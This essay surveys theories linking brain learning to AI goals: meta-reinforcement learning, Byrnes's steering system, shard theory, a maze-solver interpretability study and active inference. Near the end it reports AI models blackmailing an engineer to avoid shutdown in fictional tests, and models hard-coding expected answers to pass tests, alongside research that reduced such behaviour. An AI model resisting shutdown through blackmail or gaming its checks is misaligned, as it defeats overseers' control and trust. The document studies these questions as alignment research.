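In 2018 that was a hypothesis. Monkeys do learn to learn, and prefrontal neurons do track choices and rewards, but Wang and colleagues simulated experiments that others had already published and tested no animals of their own. They proposed experiments that could count against the theory. For example, the theory predicts that disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task should interfere with strategies that rely on the task's structure. Five years later, *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*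 (2023), which Wang and Botvinick co-wrote, still said only that the process "plausibly occurs" in the brain.

The network used a design called long short-term memory, which has gates that control what it stores, keeps and passes on. Neuroscientists have a theory that the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, controls similar gates for the prefrontal cortex. Cannell had pointed out the parallel in 2015. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design inspired the theory of the striatum, so this part of the resemblance can't count as an independent discovery that brains and machines use the same mechanism.

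Experiments on animals have since supported part of the model. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied mice in a task where the better option kept switching. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the animals' improvement from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while their learning within a session depended on activity in that region. These findings match the division between slow and fast learning that Wang and colleagues proposed, but they do not show that dopamine directs the slow part.

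*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) tested dopamine's role in the fast part of learning, also in mice. The mice used rewards to work out which of two ports was currently better. When the experimenters manipulated dopamine with light, the results indicated that dopamine did not cause the changes in the mice's beliefs about which port was better. Wang and colleagues had suggested, in DeepMind's summary of their model, that dopamine also carries information about the structure of a task. This result counts against that suggestion, at least for this task, but leaves open whether dopamine trains the cortex over longer periods.

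The 2024 paper also offers a rival model. The cortex learns by predicting what the animal will observe, while the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learn which actions to take through reinforcement learning. This model also reproduced the animals' behaviour, so a network that behaves like an animal is weak evidence about what trained the animal's cortex.

For *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded prefrontal activity in rats as they learned that food at a location ran out and later returned. The patterns of activity changed systematically as the rats learned the rule, but the researchers describe the circuits and computations behind such learning as "poorly understood".

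### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, also commented on Scholl's post. He thought "mesa-optimizer" a poor description of the relation between dopamine and the cortex, and preferred "steered optimizer". Byrnes had been writing about the brain since 2019, and in 2022 he set out his theory in a series called *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

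Byrnes calls the part of the brain that learns from experience the learning system. It includes the cortex, most of the striatum and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Its output is useless at first. The steering system is the hardwired part that trains it. This is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it reacts to things like pain, sweetness and sudden movement. Genes can build a steering system that rewards the taste of sugar without containing a description of a biscuit tin. A child's learning system then discovers biscuit tins and comes to want what is in them.

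Byrnes's evidence is mostly anatomical. The cortex has a similar structure throughout, which suggests that its regions run similar algorithms. Newborn babies seem to rely mainly on the brainstem. Some parts of the learning system, such as the cerebellum, appear to scramble their input in locally random ways, which would make little sense unless later stages learned to interpret the result. None of this evidence depends on machine learning. But Cannell had also argued from uniform structure, and Byrnes linked to Cannell's essay in several of his early posts, so they did not independently conclude that people learn most of what they know. Byrnes gives the reward system a much larger role than Cannell does. On Byrnes's account, two children with the same upbringing but very different innate drives would grow up to want different things.

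The theory also led Byrnes to reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) gives the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, in which an inner algorithm plays the game and an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve it. When the brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. Byrnes expects people to write AGI's learning algorithm themselves, as they have written other learning algorithms, rather than use an automated search to find it. AI training would then correspond to what a brain learns in one lifetime. One critic replied that the post ignored how often large-scale training has worked better than careful hand design.

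Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, made a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal may go through an enormous number of learning steps in its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies, and evolution makes only a slight change to the next generation. AI training, by contrast, changes the network directly. If Byrnes and Pope are right, people's indifference to spreading their genes is poor evidence about what a trained AI will want, and the way children acquire goals from their rewards and experiences is a better comparison.

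Byrnes studies brain-like AI because he thinks researchers may copy or reinvent the brain's learning system before anyone knows what reward signals would make it safe. He suspects that the steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the source of people's concern for one another, and that engineers could adapt it if they understood it. He has therefore urged neuroscientists to work out these regions before the cortex, since understanding the cortex would help people build powerful AI.

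In his two *Foom & Doom* essays of June 2025, Byrnes predicted that superintelligence would come from a new, more brain-like kind of AI rather than from large language models. He expected it to need surprisingly little computing power and, by default, to pursue its goals ruthlessly. That December he called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions, and he planned to continue that work in 2026. Language models have advanced a great deal since his forecast, which counts against it. His concern about rewards may still apply to them, because companies now train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied in 2025 that language models still owe most of their abilities, and much of their good behaviour, to imitating human writing.

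## Shard theory: human values as evidence about AI, 2022 to 2026

Pope's comparison of AI training with what a person learns in one lifetime is also the basis of shard theory, according to his interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). His co-author, Alex Turner, argued that anyone who wants to know how human-compatible values can form should find out how they formed in people, because humans are the only general intelligence known to develop them.

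### From a sip of juice to a value

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex starts out locally random. Genes lay out its large-scale plan but do not set most of the connections between nearby neurons, so people have to learn most of the knowledge stored there. The second is that the brain does self-supervised learning, building a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense and think next. The third is that it does reinforcement learning. When hardwired circuits deliver a reward, the brain becomes more likely to repeat, in similar situations, the thoughts and actions that led to it.

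The first assumption leaves a puzzle about where values come from. Genes can hardwire a reward for sugar, as in Byrnes's theory, but they cannot easily build a circuit that makes a person fear death, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself, in neurons whose location the genes have no way to specify. Pope and Turner conclude that most values must grow out of a few crude rewards. Their main example is a baby who comes to value juice:

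1. A hungry baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. A hardwired circuit detects the sugar and delivers a reward, so she is more likely to grab a pouch in front of her next time. So far this is only a reflex.
2. Meanwhile, by predicting her surroundings, she builds up a rough model of the room that includes things she can't currently see.
3. One day there is juice behind her and she happens to turn around. The pouch comes into view, the reflex does the rest, and the reward strengthens turning around as well as grabbing. It does so for situations in which her model places juice behind her.
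4. After many such episodes, she has a collection of learned responses that steer her towards juice from many starting points. Pope and Turner call this collection a juice shard.
5. When she learns to plan, the shard "bids" for plans that her model of the world expects to end in juice. Other shards bid for other plans, and her choice depends on which of them the situation activates and how strongly.

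The same process could produce social values. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Pope and Turner also use the theory to explain why someone might avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. At the entrance the desire for sweets is weak, so other values can lead the person to take a route that keeps it weak.

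The juice shard favours juice. The baby had no concept of reward when the responses formed, so none of them aims at reward. An adult who could wire an electrode into their own reward circuits would foresee that doing so would make them stop caring about their friends or their dog. Because they care about them now, they would have a reason not to do it. On this account, people act on values that past rewards created and do not try to maximise reward itself.

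### Reward as a cause of goals

Turner had argued for the same conclusion about AI a few weeks earlier, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward. Turner thinks reinforcement learning will not usually produce one. When you eat pizza with friends, the taste strengthens the thoughts that brought you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the taste does little to strengthen thoughts about reward.

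The arithmetic of REINFORCE, one of the algorithms the essay covers, makes the point clearer. In its simplest form each action has a strength h, and the noisy-choice rule with β set to 1 turns the strengths into probabilities p. After the agent takes action a and receives a reward R, the strengths change as follows:

change in h_a = learning rate × R × (1 − p_a)

change in h_b = −learning rate × R × p_b, for every other action b

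Suppose a robot can put rubbish in a bin, wander off, or press the button that delivers its rewards, and at first does each a third of the time. It bins the rubbish and a trainer gives it a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the strength of its tendency to bin rubbish goes up by 2/3 and the strengths of the other two tendencies go down by 1/3. The robot will now bin the rubbish 58 per cent of the time and press the button only 21 per cent of the time, so the reward has made reward-seeking less likely. Reward appears in the update formula only as a multiplier, and the robot could learn the whole task without representing reward.

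If the robot had happened to press the button first, however, the same formula would have strengthened its tendency to press it. Turner's answer is to keep the button away from an AI until it can foresee how pressing it would change its values. An AI that cares about tidying up by then will leave the button alone, because it will see that pressing it would make it care about something else. This answer assumes that the AI develops the right values before it gets a chance to press the button.

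Turner's view seems to conflict with textbook theorems that some reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs need conditions that no real agent meets. In value iteration, for example, the high value of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world spreads back step by step to wherever you are, and you set off to find it. A real agent learns from what it has done, and one that tried every action would soon die.

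Another objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select agents that want reward. Turner points out that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, as redness did in Hubinger's maze example. Turner also cites people's indifference to spreading their genes, even though evolution selected for spreading them. Pope later rejected evolution as evidence about AI, but this doesn't really conflict with Turner's argument, which uses evolution only as a counterexample to a general rule and so needs only a loose comparison.

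The human evidence is less favourable than the juice story suggests. In the essay, Turner calls people the strongest evidence *for* reward-seeking, since some value reward strongly and many seem to value it a little. A footnote guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to "model-free" algorithms, which strengthen actions directly and do not plan with a model of the world. Critics soon pointed out that people do plan, at least for important decisions. If the claim covers only model-free learners, people are not an example of it, and the fact that they seldom chase reward cannot support it in any simple way.

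*two notions of a goal*, another online essay, adds that people keep acquiring goals while they act, whereas an AI model whose training has stopped only chooses actions. A child's liking for juice can fade or change over decades, but such a model keeps the dispositions it had when training ended.

### What the neuroscience supports

Pope and Turner give their evidence for each assumption in an appendix. For the assumption that the cortex starts out random, they rely mostly on Byrnes's case for learning from scratch. They add, as weak evidence, that human babies take a very long time to become independent, which would be odd if genes had wired most of the cortex. Neither argument depends on machine learning. Genetic plans can unfold slowly too, as puberty does, so helplessness at birth does not show that all later development is learned. The agreement between Byrnes and shard theory is not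 independent evidence, because Pope and Turner refer readers to Byrnes, and *Shard Theory*, the overview from within the programme, thanks Byrnes for feedback.

They offer three kinds of support for self-supervised learning. The first is a rule that physiologists have found at many connections between neurons: the connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Earlier signals therefore come to anticipate later ones. The second is that certain cells in the hippocampus, each of which responds to a particular place, can fire in sequence for places the animal is about to visit. These first two are findings about real neurons and don't depend on language models. They show that brains contain something that could support prediction and that animals represent what lies ahead, but they don't establish the much larger claim that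 prediction errors train the cortex as a whole.

In the third item, Pope and Turner write that if predictive processing is an accurate account of the brain, then the brain obviously does self-supervised learning. This is true but adds almost nothing, because predictive processing, which itself borrowed from machine learning, already holds that the brain learns by predicting its input. Unless separate experiments have confirmed the theory, citing it in support of self-supervised learning only restates the assumption.

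Reinforcement learning has the best evidence of the three. Animal trainers routinely use rewards to teach complicated behaviour, and the appendix mentions experiments in which mice learned to control the activity of a single neuron in their motor cortex. Thorndike and Pavlov established the basic facts of conditioning decades before anyone wrote a learning program. One reader added the 1920 "Little Albert" experiment, in which John Watson and Rosalie Rayner struck a steel bar behind an 11-month-old baby each time he touched a white rat. The baby came to fear the rat, and then also a rabbit, a dog and a sealskin coat. The experiment had only one subject, but the spread of his fear to similar objects is the kind of learning that shard theory describes.

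The appendix also cites Schultz's recordings and the optogenetic experiments. The interpretation of the recordings depends partly on TD learning. The optogenetic results depend on it less, because a rat that returns to a food port after stimulation has learned something whether or not the TD equation is right. Shard theory also depends less on the equation, because it needs only some signal that strengthens whatever led to a good outcome. It could therefore withstand challenges to the dopamine theory that would refute a strict TD account.

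A different result from animal learning is harder for shard theory to explain. Rats learn to avoid a signal that comes before intensely salty water. If experimenters then deprive the rats of salt, the signal attracts them, even though their past experience of it was unpleasant. The body's current needs seem able to change a learned signal's value without any new reward. A reader raised this result under Pope and Turner's post, along with the fact that hormones prepare a mother to care for her young even though she may never have done so before. The reply conceded that a version of shard theory with only reward and prediction "loses points" on both.

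A 2024 essay also called *Shard Theory* evaluates whether the theory is true of humans and reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits research on conditioning, but the theory neglects top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less dependent on context. For instance, a person who decides to become vegetarian can change what they eat at home and in restaurants all at once.

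The step that matters most for alignment is the one from reward to values such as honesty or concern for strangers, and none of the items in the appendix tests it. One reader withheld judgement until someone could say exactly what the innate rewards are, and pointed out that sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else.

Turner was more confident. When another reader complained that shard theory resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback and so seems to share its flaws, Turner replied that, if the theory is true, a process of that kind is the only one known to have produced human values, so arguments that it cannot work for AI must be missing something. Turner allowed that brains and networks might differ in what they find easy to learn. But the reply also depends on the theory being true of people, and much of its plausibility as an account of people comes from the success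 of reinforcement learning in machines.

### The lamprey and the word "option"

One reader thought that neuroscientists had already arrived at the same theory. The reader quoted a passage about the lamprey, a parasitic fish, from Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*, as excerpted in Scott Alexander's review. Different regions of the lamprey's pallium, the counterpart of our cortex, specialise in behaviours such as tracking prey or fleeing from predators. Each region sends a "bid" to the striatum, and the strongest bid gets control of the muscles. Guyenet calls the regions "option generators". Shards also bid in Pope and Turner's theory, and the reader considered this similarity "independent corroboration" that made their theory more likely to be right.

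Another reader noticed that Guyenet's wording closely matched that of hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns whole skills as well as single actions. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh called such a skill an "option" and defined it by the situations in which it can start, a rule for acting and a condition for stopping. If Guyenet had taken his terms from that field, the lamprey example would have repeated the same machine-learning idea.

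The terms seem to have a different history. In the same year, Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, are a central device for choosing between parts of the brain that compete for the same muscles. They treated this as a general design problem, which robot builders also face. They called the urgency of each request "salience", and Guyenet's bids play the same role. The description of the lamprey's anatomy comes largely from Sten Grillner's laboratory in Stockholm, which found that its basal ganglia are built much like a mammal's. "Option" is an ordinary English word, so its appearance in both places is weak evidence of borrowing. The account of the lamprey therefore draws partly on engineering, but its main source is anatomy and it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

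The lamprey supports the idea that tendencies to act compete for control, but it leaves open how an animal gets those tendencies. In this passage, Guyenet describes regions that each have a particular job, without claiming that past rewards created them. His description would fit a fish whose brain came with fixed programs for hunting and fleeing just as well, and that is close to the view that Pope and Turner reject.

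Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, judged most of the theory's claims true or nearly so, but wrote that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". He traced most of them to work on predictive processing and active inference and to older models of the mind as a group of agents. He found the new claims confused, such as the one about what genes cannot directly specify, and thought the new vocabulary made existing research harder to find. Pope and Turner had started from several of the same ideas as the older work, so some of the theory's agreement with it is unsurprising. A reader who sees "shards" in one place and competing sub-agents in another may mistake them for separate discoveries.

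### If genes can't reach values, why are values heritable?

Several readers thought shard theory was refuted by twin studies suggesting that genes partly explain why political attitudes run in families. One critic of the theory's "blank slate" view of values cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation between people, and growing up in the same family usually accounted for very little. The critic put the genetic share at about 40 per cent for political values. The critic also objected that genes do not need to locate a finished trait to influence it, because evolution keeps the variants that work, which is how it produced the spine and the heart.

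Turner replied that a trait can be heritable even if no gene contains a description of it. Mathematical ability, for example, is heritable, but our ancestors were under no pressure to do algebra, so genes probably do not hardwire it. They might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how neurons connect at random before learning begins. Engineers choose similar settings before training a neural network, and these can change what it learns from the same data. Genes might influence political views just as indirectly, for example by making a child more sensitive to threats or more rewarded by new experiences.

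This answers the charge of inconsistency. Heritability measures how much genetic differences explain the differences between people in a given population, not how genes produce those differences. The comparison with the spine also leaves out part of Pope and Turner's argument, because a learned concept, unlike a spine, need not form in the same place in everybody. Nor do the twin studies show that upbringing is unimportant for values in general. As another reader pointed out, researchers usually conduct such studies within one culture, so the studies cannot detect the effect of values that the whole culture shares.

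But the reply limits what the theory can predict. A defender of the theory said that it does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. A theory that fits heritabilities of 20 and 60 per cent equally well gets no support from a figure of 49 per cent. And if inherited settings matter as much as Turner allows, two people with the same rewards could end up with quite different values, so a list of rewards will not be enough to predict an AI's values. Readers also pointed to evidence that some fears are much easier to learn than others, which suggests that genes shape particular values more closely than a general setting would.

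### Looking inside a maze-solver

Researchers had less need to argue from people to AI once they could examine trained networks directly. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied a network that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within five squares of the top-right corner in each direction, so a network could have done well by heading for either the cheese or the corner. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

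The network's choices were partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes, a simple statistical model used three distances, such as the distance to the cheese from the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided. It predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team allowed for the number of steps needed to get there. This resembles the sweets aisle, where seeing the sweets matters more than the length of the walk, but it might also reflect the network's design, which processes the maze as a picture.

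The team found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network's processing, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They copied the activity of those channels from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at the dividing square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been somewhere else in the first maze, and in 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other ways to track it.

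For its time, this experiment was good evidence that training on one reward can give a network several goals, and that the situation affects which one it follows. The experiment used no brain data, so it tests shard theory's claim about AI independently. But the network had only 3.5 million parameters and no reward button to press, so the experiment could not show whether a more capable system would come to pursue reward itself.

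### What changes a language model's values

Language models differ from both the baby and the maze-solver because they are trained on text about almost everything, including reward, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner argued in 2022 that reward-seeking would rarely start because, early in training, an agent has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner has since withdrawn that argument for language models and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before.

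Turner still defends the main claim, and distinguishes cheating from wanting reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to do the task, but this need not mean that it cares about the score. Some critics reply that models cheat because they optimise reward. Both motives lead to the same cheating, so behaviour alone often cannot settle the question. Turner has proposed a test that could settle it, in which the claim fails if ordinary reinforcement learning produces a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and, given a clear choice, takes reward over the finished task more than 70 per cent of the time.

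*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about how values form in such models. Some of Anthropic's Claude models had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent.

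A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced the same improvement. These conversations look very different from the test, yet the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

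Shard theory is consistent with much of this. It holds that training strengthens the thoughts behind an action as well as the action, so good reasons should matter. Turner had urged developers in his essay to build good thinking in an agent instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximise. The models also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if their good behaviour were partly tied to a context. However, most of these experiments trained the model to imitate text, without using rewards. The theory also has no measure of how similar two situations must be for a value to carry over, so it could have explained the failure of the advice conversations as easily as their success.

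Another of the team's results is harder to reconcile with shard theory. They trained models to predict documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. With a large set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on different documents about how they should behave. In Pope and Turner's account of people, prediction builds the model of the world and reward builds the values, but in language models prediction evidently helps to build both. Kutasov and colleagues think that the original misbehaviour also came from prediction,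 because where safety training had left gaps, the models fell back on what they had learned to expect of an AI from the text they were trained on.

Anthropic's own researchers place different emphasis on how far such training reaches. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This sounds more like a collection of shards than a single character. But it is a team's summary of its experience, and poor generalisation is common in machine learning and has many possible causes. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. To find out whether a model is acting on a learned value or pursuing reward, researchers will increasingly have to examine its internal activity, as Mini and colleagues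 did with the cheese-seeking network.

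## Active inference as a general theory of agents, 2018 to 2026

Jan Kulveit traced much of shard theory to older work, including active inference, Karl Friston's theory of how agents act. Active inference grew out of Friston's 2005 theory of the cortex, in which the brain lowers free energy by changing its own activity and connections. Friston soon added that an animal can also lower free energy by moving to change what it senses until that matches its prediction. For example, if you predict that you are holding a cup but you aren't, you can either revise the prediction or pick up the cup.

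He then extended the argument beyond brains. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so a thing that keeps its free energy low also avoids observations that would be improbable for a thing of its kind. A fish lives in water, so dry land would be very surprising in this technical sense. Anything that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states, so one can describe it as if it were minimising surprise. This is the free energy principle. In *The lure of free energy* (2013), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarked that an account of signals in the visual cortex had quickly become an explanation of perception, action and "the very possibility of life".

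Once the theory grew from an account of the cortex into a description that fits anything that persists, recordings from neurons could no longer contradict it. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025), Friston, Parr and colleagues acknowledge that this description is "somewhat tautological" and say that anyone building an agent with it must still specify the agent's model of the world.

### Markov blankets

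A theory about things in general needs a way to define the boundary between a thing and its surroundings. Friston uses the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain it with a burglar alarm. A power surge can set the alarm off, and so can movement, whether by a burglar or the neighbour's cat. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

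If you know whether the alarm rang and how bad John's tinnitus is, nothing else in the story, including the burglar, the cat and Gloria's call, helps you predict whether John will phone. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call. In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The movement's blanket consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, once you know that the alarm rang, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely.

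In 2013 Friston applied the idea to a simulated "primordial soup" of particles in a thick fluid. He treated the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of a thing and identified their blanket. He called blanket particles "sensory" if the outside directly affected them and "active" otherwise. The blanket surrounded the inside rather like a cell membrane. On this view, the inside of an organism interacts with the world only through its blanket, and one can read its internal states as a guess about what is outside.

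### A choice between two actions

The variational free energy of the earlier theory measures how well a guess fits an observation that has already arrived. To choose between actions, an agent must also consider observations that it has not made yet. Active inference uses expected free energy, G, which in one common form is:

G(action) = −E[ln P(o)] − expected information gain

P(o) is the agent's preference for an observation, written as a probability, and E is the average over the observations that the action might produce. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world after and before the observation. The agent favours actions with a low G, which bring preferred outcomes, useful information or both.

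Suppose a rat knows that there is cheese at either the left or the right end of a maze, with equal probability. It can eat a stale crumb now or look at an arrow that points to the cheese. It assigns a preference of 0.2 to eating the crumb, 0.15 to seeing an arrow that points left, and 0.15 to seeing one that points right. The remaining 0.5 belongs to outcomes that neither action can produce at this step, such as getting the cheese.

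| Action | −E[ln P(o)] | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the crumb | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Look at a reliable arrow | 1.897 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| Look at an arrow that is right 80 per cent of the time | 1.897 | 0.193 | 1.704 |

The rat prefers the crumb as an outcome, but it looks at the arrow first because a reliable arrow resolves a question with two equally likely answers, which is worth ln 2, or 0.693. If the arrow is right only 80 per cent of the time, the rat eats the crumb instead. Putting −G into the noisy-choice rule, with β set to 1, gives a 60 per cent chance that the rat looks at the reliable arrow.

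*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) derives this balance between exploring and exploiting from assumptions about the physics of large organisms. Reinforcement learning programmers often add a separate curiosity bonus, which this formula makes unnecessary. Da Costa and colleagues also say that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions can in theory be rewritten as active inference. The logarithm of a preference works as a reward, so in the example the crumb is worth ln(0.2/0.15), or about 0.29, more than the sight of an arrow.

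*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) disputes the claim that active inference contains expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice, as a special case. In one published comparison, an active inference agent read a cue before choosing an arm of a maze, while a reward-maximiser supposedly had no reason to read it. But if the right arm gives a reward of 1, the wrong arm gives −1 and the choice is final, guessing earns 0 on average and reading the cue first earns 1. An ordinary utility-maximiser that plans two steps ahead would therefore read the cue too.

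Kuhn's other example is a paraglider who can try for a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60 per cent chance of success, or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40 per cent chance. The active inference agent is indifferent. An economist can represent a cautious paraglider, who prefers the safer climb, by making each extra metre worth a little less than the one before. Kuhn also shows that a utility-maximiser with limited capacity to deliberate makes the same choices as an active inference agent whenever both can see the state of the world, and slightly different ones when they can't. An animal that explores sensibly is therefore weak evidence for active inference over the older theory of utility maximisation.

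### Beliefs that do the work of desires

Active inference represents an agent's preferences, such as a rat's liking for crumbs, as probabilities. As a theory of the brain, it treats these probabilities literally as prior beliefs, which the agent acts to make true. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which the agent assumes it has reached its goals and infers what it most probably did to reach them.

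An agent that only reduced its prediction errors would try to make its surroundings predictable, but would have no particular reason to eat. The usual solution, Kulveit told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), is that evolution has fixed some expectations. If your body temperature falls, your brain can't revise its expectation of about 37°C, so the error remains until you warm up. You also learn further expectations, such as that you wear a jacket outdoors in cold weather, and these work as goals too.

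People normally distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. If you believe that it is raining and it isn't, you should change your mind, but if you want rain, a dry day gives you no reason to stop wanting it. Filan pressed Kulveit on this distinction, asking why someone who predicts that they will see their hand holding a cup doesn't just look at a photograph of that. Kulveit replied that a static picture would not fit the rest of what the brain expects, and that sensing and acting differ mainly at the edge of the body, where muscles can change to match a prediction and light receptors can't.

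He thought this shared machinery would make people prone to wishful thinking. For example, someone who hopes to meet a friend might mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. Psychologists had already documented wishful thinking without using active inference, so this prediction is not a demanding test of the theory.

Byrnes objects that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. The mathematics can represent both cases, because the agents that Da Costa and colleagues describe have one model for predictions and another for preferences. For a patient who wants to recover but expects to die, recovery has a higher probability in the preference model than in the prediction model. But having two models keeps the distinction between belief and desire under different names. The formula gives no reason to accept the further hypothesis that the brain blurs the two.

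### From theories of the brain to language models

In March 2018 Scott Alexander tried to explain Friston's wider theory in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, written for the online readers he had introduced to predictive processing through his review of Clark. Several alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, commented on it. That December Kulveit applied such ideas to alignment in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He called his account a best guess and warned that he had no formal training in neuroscience.

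Kulveit suggested that the mind contains many subprograms, each of which tracks something such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable level and signals an error when reality falls short. On this view, a person's decisions result from bargaining or conflict among the subprograms. That would make it hard for an AI to learn what people value, because the outcomes of bargaining need not follow any consistent ranking and motivations would be hard to separate from beliefs. Kulveit gave the example of a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering. Such a person may act in ways that cause failure, because this reduces prediction error, and an AI observing them might conclude that they wanted to fail.

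One commenter replied that predictive processing adds no new problem here, because expected utility theory already contains a version of it. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's form of the theory, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can produce the same preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann had also shown, without any theory of the brain, that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes. Kulveit's post therefore gives little further reason to think that learning people's values is hard. If his account of the brain is right, however, we can use it to predict which confusions to expect.

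In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compared language models with active inference agents. Both have a model that can generate their own inputs, and both improve it by reducing prediction errors. The comparison suggests a way to think about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A language model in training is like a person who can only hear, and who overhears a different conversation from a random place and year every few minutes. If someone said "And she drew her sword", the listener could not tell whether it was history, a fantasy story or a person playing a video game, and invented worlds would seem as real as the listener's own. Kulveit and colleagues proposed presenting training documents in a more stable context and marking which text the model wrote itself.

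The main difference they found concerns feedback. A language model does act, since people publish its text, follow its plans and feed its output into other software. But people see the effect of a movement at once, whereas in 2023 the effects of a model's words reached its training only when developers trained a successor on newer text, perhaps a year later. Kulveit and colleagues described three ways to tighten this loop:

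1. Developers train the next model on web pages that contain the previous model's output.
2. They fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously from users' responses.

They predicted that a tighter loop between action and perception would make models more like agents, which act to make the world match their predictions, and more aware of themselves. Similarly, a person who could see only the feeds from dozens of security cameras could find themselves most quickly by waving and looking for the figure that waved.

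Filan objected that the loop between a model's outputs and its inputs is already closed, because the model reads each word it writes before producing the next. Kulveit agreed that this happens during a conversation, but said the model does not permanently learn from it. He also acknowledged that a model trained only to predict text has nothing like an animal's fixed expectation that its body will be warm. Later training may give a model some fixed beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, but Filan noted that people can remove such training cheaply.

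Language models have become much more like agents since 2023, as the paper predicted. But it said that this could happen "without intentional effort", and companies have worked hard to make it happen, including by rewarding models for completing tasks. Their success therefore doesn't show that closing the loop would have been enough. Kulveit's observation that many models identified themselves as ChatGPT after training on internet text is also poor evidence for active inference, because any system that imitates text about chatbots would tend to use the most common name.

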